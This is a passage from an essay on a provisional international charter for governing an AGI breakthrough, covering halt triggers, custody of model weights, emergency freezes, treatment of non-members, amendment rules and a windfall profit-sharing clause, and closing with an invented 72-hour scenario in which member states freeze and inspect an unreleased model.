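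A panel can weigh all these kinds of evidence and notice things nobody listed in advance, but it can also split, as the people arguing about Astra did. Governments may appoint loyal members, companies may withhold information, and experts who have publicly predicted that AGI is near or far may find it hard to admit a mistake. Founders could limit these problems by choosing the members before anyone knows whose system they will judge, and by giving them a deadline and the right to see the evidence.

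Such a panel could use financial markets as a partial check. Halperin argues that real (after-inflation) interest rates should rise by about one percentage point for every extra point of economic growth that investors expect. No single company could easily fake such a rise. But rates also move for other reasons. They had already risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres. Roytburg also mentions a study that found long-term US government bond yields falling slightly around major model releases. Markets also can't react to a secret breakthrough.

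The best trigger depends on what it sets off. Aguilera Briones distinguishes a definition used for a public verdict from one used to start protective action early, which can reasonably have a higher rate of false alarms. Hastings-Woodhouse similarly wants developers to report capabilities well before they become dangerous enough to justify a pause. A charter could therefore let any one of several indicators start an inspection and a short halt, but require a panel's judgement before a longer halt.

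A calculation with invented numbers shows why the standards should differ. Suppose missing a real breakthrough would do 200 times as much harm as a needless three-day halt, and that the halt would prevent all of that harm. The halt is then worth ordering whenever the chance that the report is right exceeds 1 in 200, or 0.5%. If a longer suspension did 40 times as much harm as the short halt, the chance would have to exceed 20%. Overseers can therefore act briefly on weak evidence without claiming that AGI has arrived, and the charter might not need to use the term.

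### Custody and the power to halt

Who holds the model's weights and runs the machines affects whether the body's decisions can be carried out. A developer that keeps the only copy of the weights and runs all the machines can ignore an order to stop. If one state held everything instead, it could ignore the order too. Splitting the weights or the keys among several parties would prevent this, but a few of them might then block legitimate work.

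The founders can't postpone custody of the model weights, because nobody can recall them once they are published or stolen. Negotiators might draft a halt clause in an afternoon, but building data centres that several parties can shut down could take years. Engineers should therefore start with custody, although they can't hand out the keys until they know who the members are.

The main choice in deciding who can order a halt is between speed and broad agreement. A full vote of states would be slow, but one official with the power to order a halt could make a serious mistake or take a bribe. A charter could let a few officials order a short halt and require a wider vote to extend it. If the founders don't settle this, the developer will decide both when to stop and when to restart, as OpenAI did during its 11-day pause.

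The people who can halt a system also have to hear about the danger in time. Engineers working on the model will usually know first. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the American system for urgent intelligence as it operated in 1979. Any government official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could send it. The message went to all recipients at once and took priority over other traffic. An AI body could copy the simultaneous delivery but avoid a single gatekeeper, who might belong to the country under suspicion. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes giving a worried employee a representative who can argue the case without revealing the employee's name.

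### Outsiders and amendments

Members have to decide early how to treat countries that don't join, because they can't take back chips they have already sold. They could offer outsiders access to AI products in return for restraint, cut off trade with those that refuse, or try to disrupt dangerous projects. Forethought's draft treaty would let members buy the most advanced chips and require two-thirds of the votes to decide whether a non-member was in good standing. If the founders don't settle how to treat outsiders, a member's companies could move their training runs to a non-member country.

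Chips need to be registered before the breakthrough, or inspectors may never find out where they all are. Particular penalties can be settled later, since a sanction that would hurt one country may hardly affect another.

The rules for amendment come late in the table, but they protect every item above them. If a simple majority can rewrite any clause, the winner of the race could remove the limits by persuading only a few members. If every change needs unanimity, one member can keep an obsolete test in force for years. Separate rules for technical details and basic rights would avoid both problems, provided members without a leading developer have some power to block changes to the basic rights.

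Two smaller rules would help. A change to a test should apply only to later results, so that nobody can move a threshold after seeing a score. If the charter has an expiry date, it shouldn't expire while a system is suspended.

### A promise to share the income

The promise to share income needs to come first, because a company has the strongest reason to make it before knowing whether it will win the race to AGI. The details can come later, since governments can change taxes and payments every year.

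*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) describes a legally binding promise by a company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large compared with the world economy. Most companies will never earn that much, so the expected cost of signing is low, and signing may earn them goodwill.

If world output is $120 trillion a year and a company has promised, for example, 20% of any profit above 1% of that output, the threshold is $1.2 trillion. Roytburg describes Nvidia's quarter before Huang's September post as the most profitable in the history of capitalism. Nvidia took in $96 billion that quarter. Four such quarters would bring in $384 billion, less than a third of the threshold, even if all of it were profit. A company with $3 trillion in annual profit would owe 20% of the $1.8 trillion above the threshold, which is $360 billion, or about $45 for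 each of eight billion people.

The clause has an advantage over most of the other matters because a profit figure triggers it, so nobody has to define AGI. But a company could keep its reported profit down by spending more on research, or move the profitable business to an affiliate that hadn't signed. A company with enough power might refuse to pay. The clause also gives nobody a say over the system itself.

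The formula for dividing the money can safely wait. Forethought's draft would divide half of the shares reserved for countries in good standing equally among those countries and the other half by population. If 193 countries divided the $360 billion the same way, a country of 100,000 people would get about $9,350 per person and a country of 1.4 billion about $23. Many people would find that gap absurd, but governments could correct it the following year.

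### 72 hours under an illustrative charter

A minimal provisional charter could be short. The invented example below leaves out a great deal but shows how the eight matters would work together.

- **Powers:** The body may inspect advanced AI systems and suspend their training, internal use, release or publication.
- **Members:** Eight states join, three of which have a leading developer.
- **Trigger:** Any member can report a system that passes a listed test, exceeds a computing limit or greatly speeds up AI research.
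- **Custody:** Copying the weights, or running more than an agreed number of copies, requires one key from the developer and one from the inspectors.
- **Halt:** Any three of five duty officers can freeze a system for 72 hours. Before the freeze ends, members must vote to lift it or to suspend the system for 30 days. Either decision needs five votes, and without one the freeze lasts another seven days and then ends.
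- **Non-members:** Members sell advanced chips only to countries that allow inspections.
- **Amendment:** Five votes can update the tests, and seven can change anything else. The charter expires after three years unless members renew it, but never during a freeze or suspension.
- **Income:** Every leading developer has signed a promise to share extreme profits.

On a Monday at 9 a.m., Country A reports an unreleased model at a company in Country B. An employee has told Country A that the model passed the listed test and took six days to finish a research project that staff had expected to take three months. Three duty officers freeze the model by noon. The company's older products keep running, so its customers notice nothing.

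Country B disputes the report. It says that the test score came from special software and that the model scores 61% under the standard set-up, below the charter's threshold of 85%. It also points out that Country C, which supports the report, has a rival developer that would gain from any delay.

Inspectors enter that evening, and by Wednesday they have test results of 60% with the standard software and 94% with the company's own. Under the charter, the highest score from any set-up the company uses counts, so the report is valid. The evidence that AI research has accelerated is less clear. The model did most of the project, but staff corrected it 14 times, and one unusually fast project may not mean much. Of the five experts advising the members, three think research has probably accelerated and two don't.

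The members vote on Thursday at 5 a.m., 68 hours after the report. They only have to decide whether the evidence justifies 30 days of closer examination, not whether the model is AGI. Five vote to suspend the model, Country B and an ally vote against, and one abstains.

With one vote fewer, they would have reached no decision, and the freeze would have continued for seven days. If the freeze instead ended automatically after 72 hours, Country B could end it by dragging out the meeting. If it lasted until members agreed to lift it, four hostile members could stop a company forever. Rivals could also file a new report every week, so the charter would have to bar a second freeze on the same evidence.

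Country B might refuse to admit the inspectors. Without their key, the company couldn't make authorised copies of the model, but B controls the building and might find a way around the lock. The other members could stop selling B chips, although that would do little about the ones it already had. They would need to agree on any stronger response beforehand, because 72 hours leaves very little time to negotiate one.
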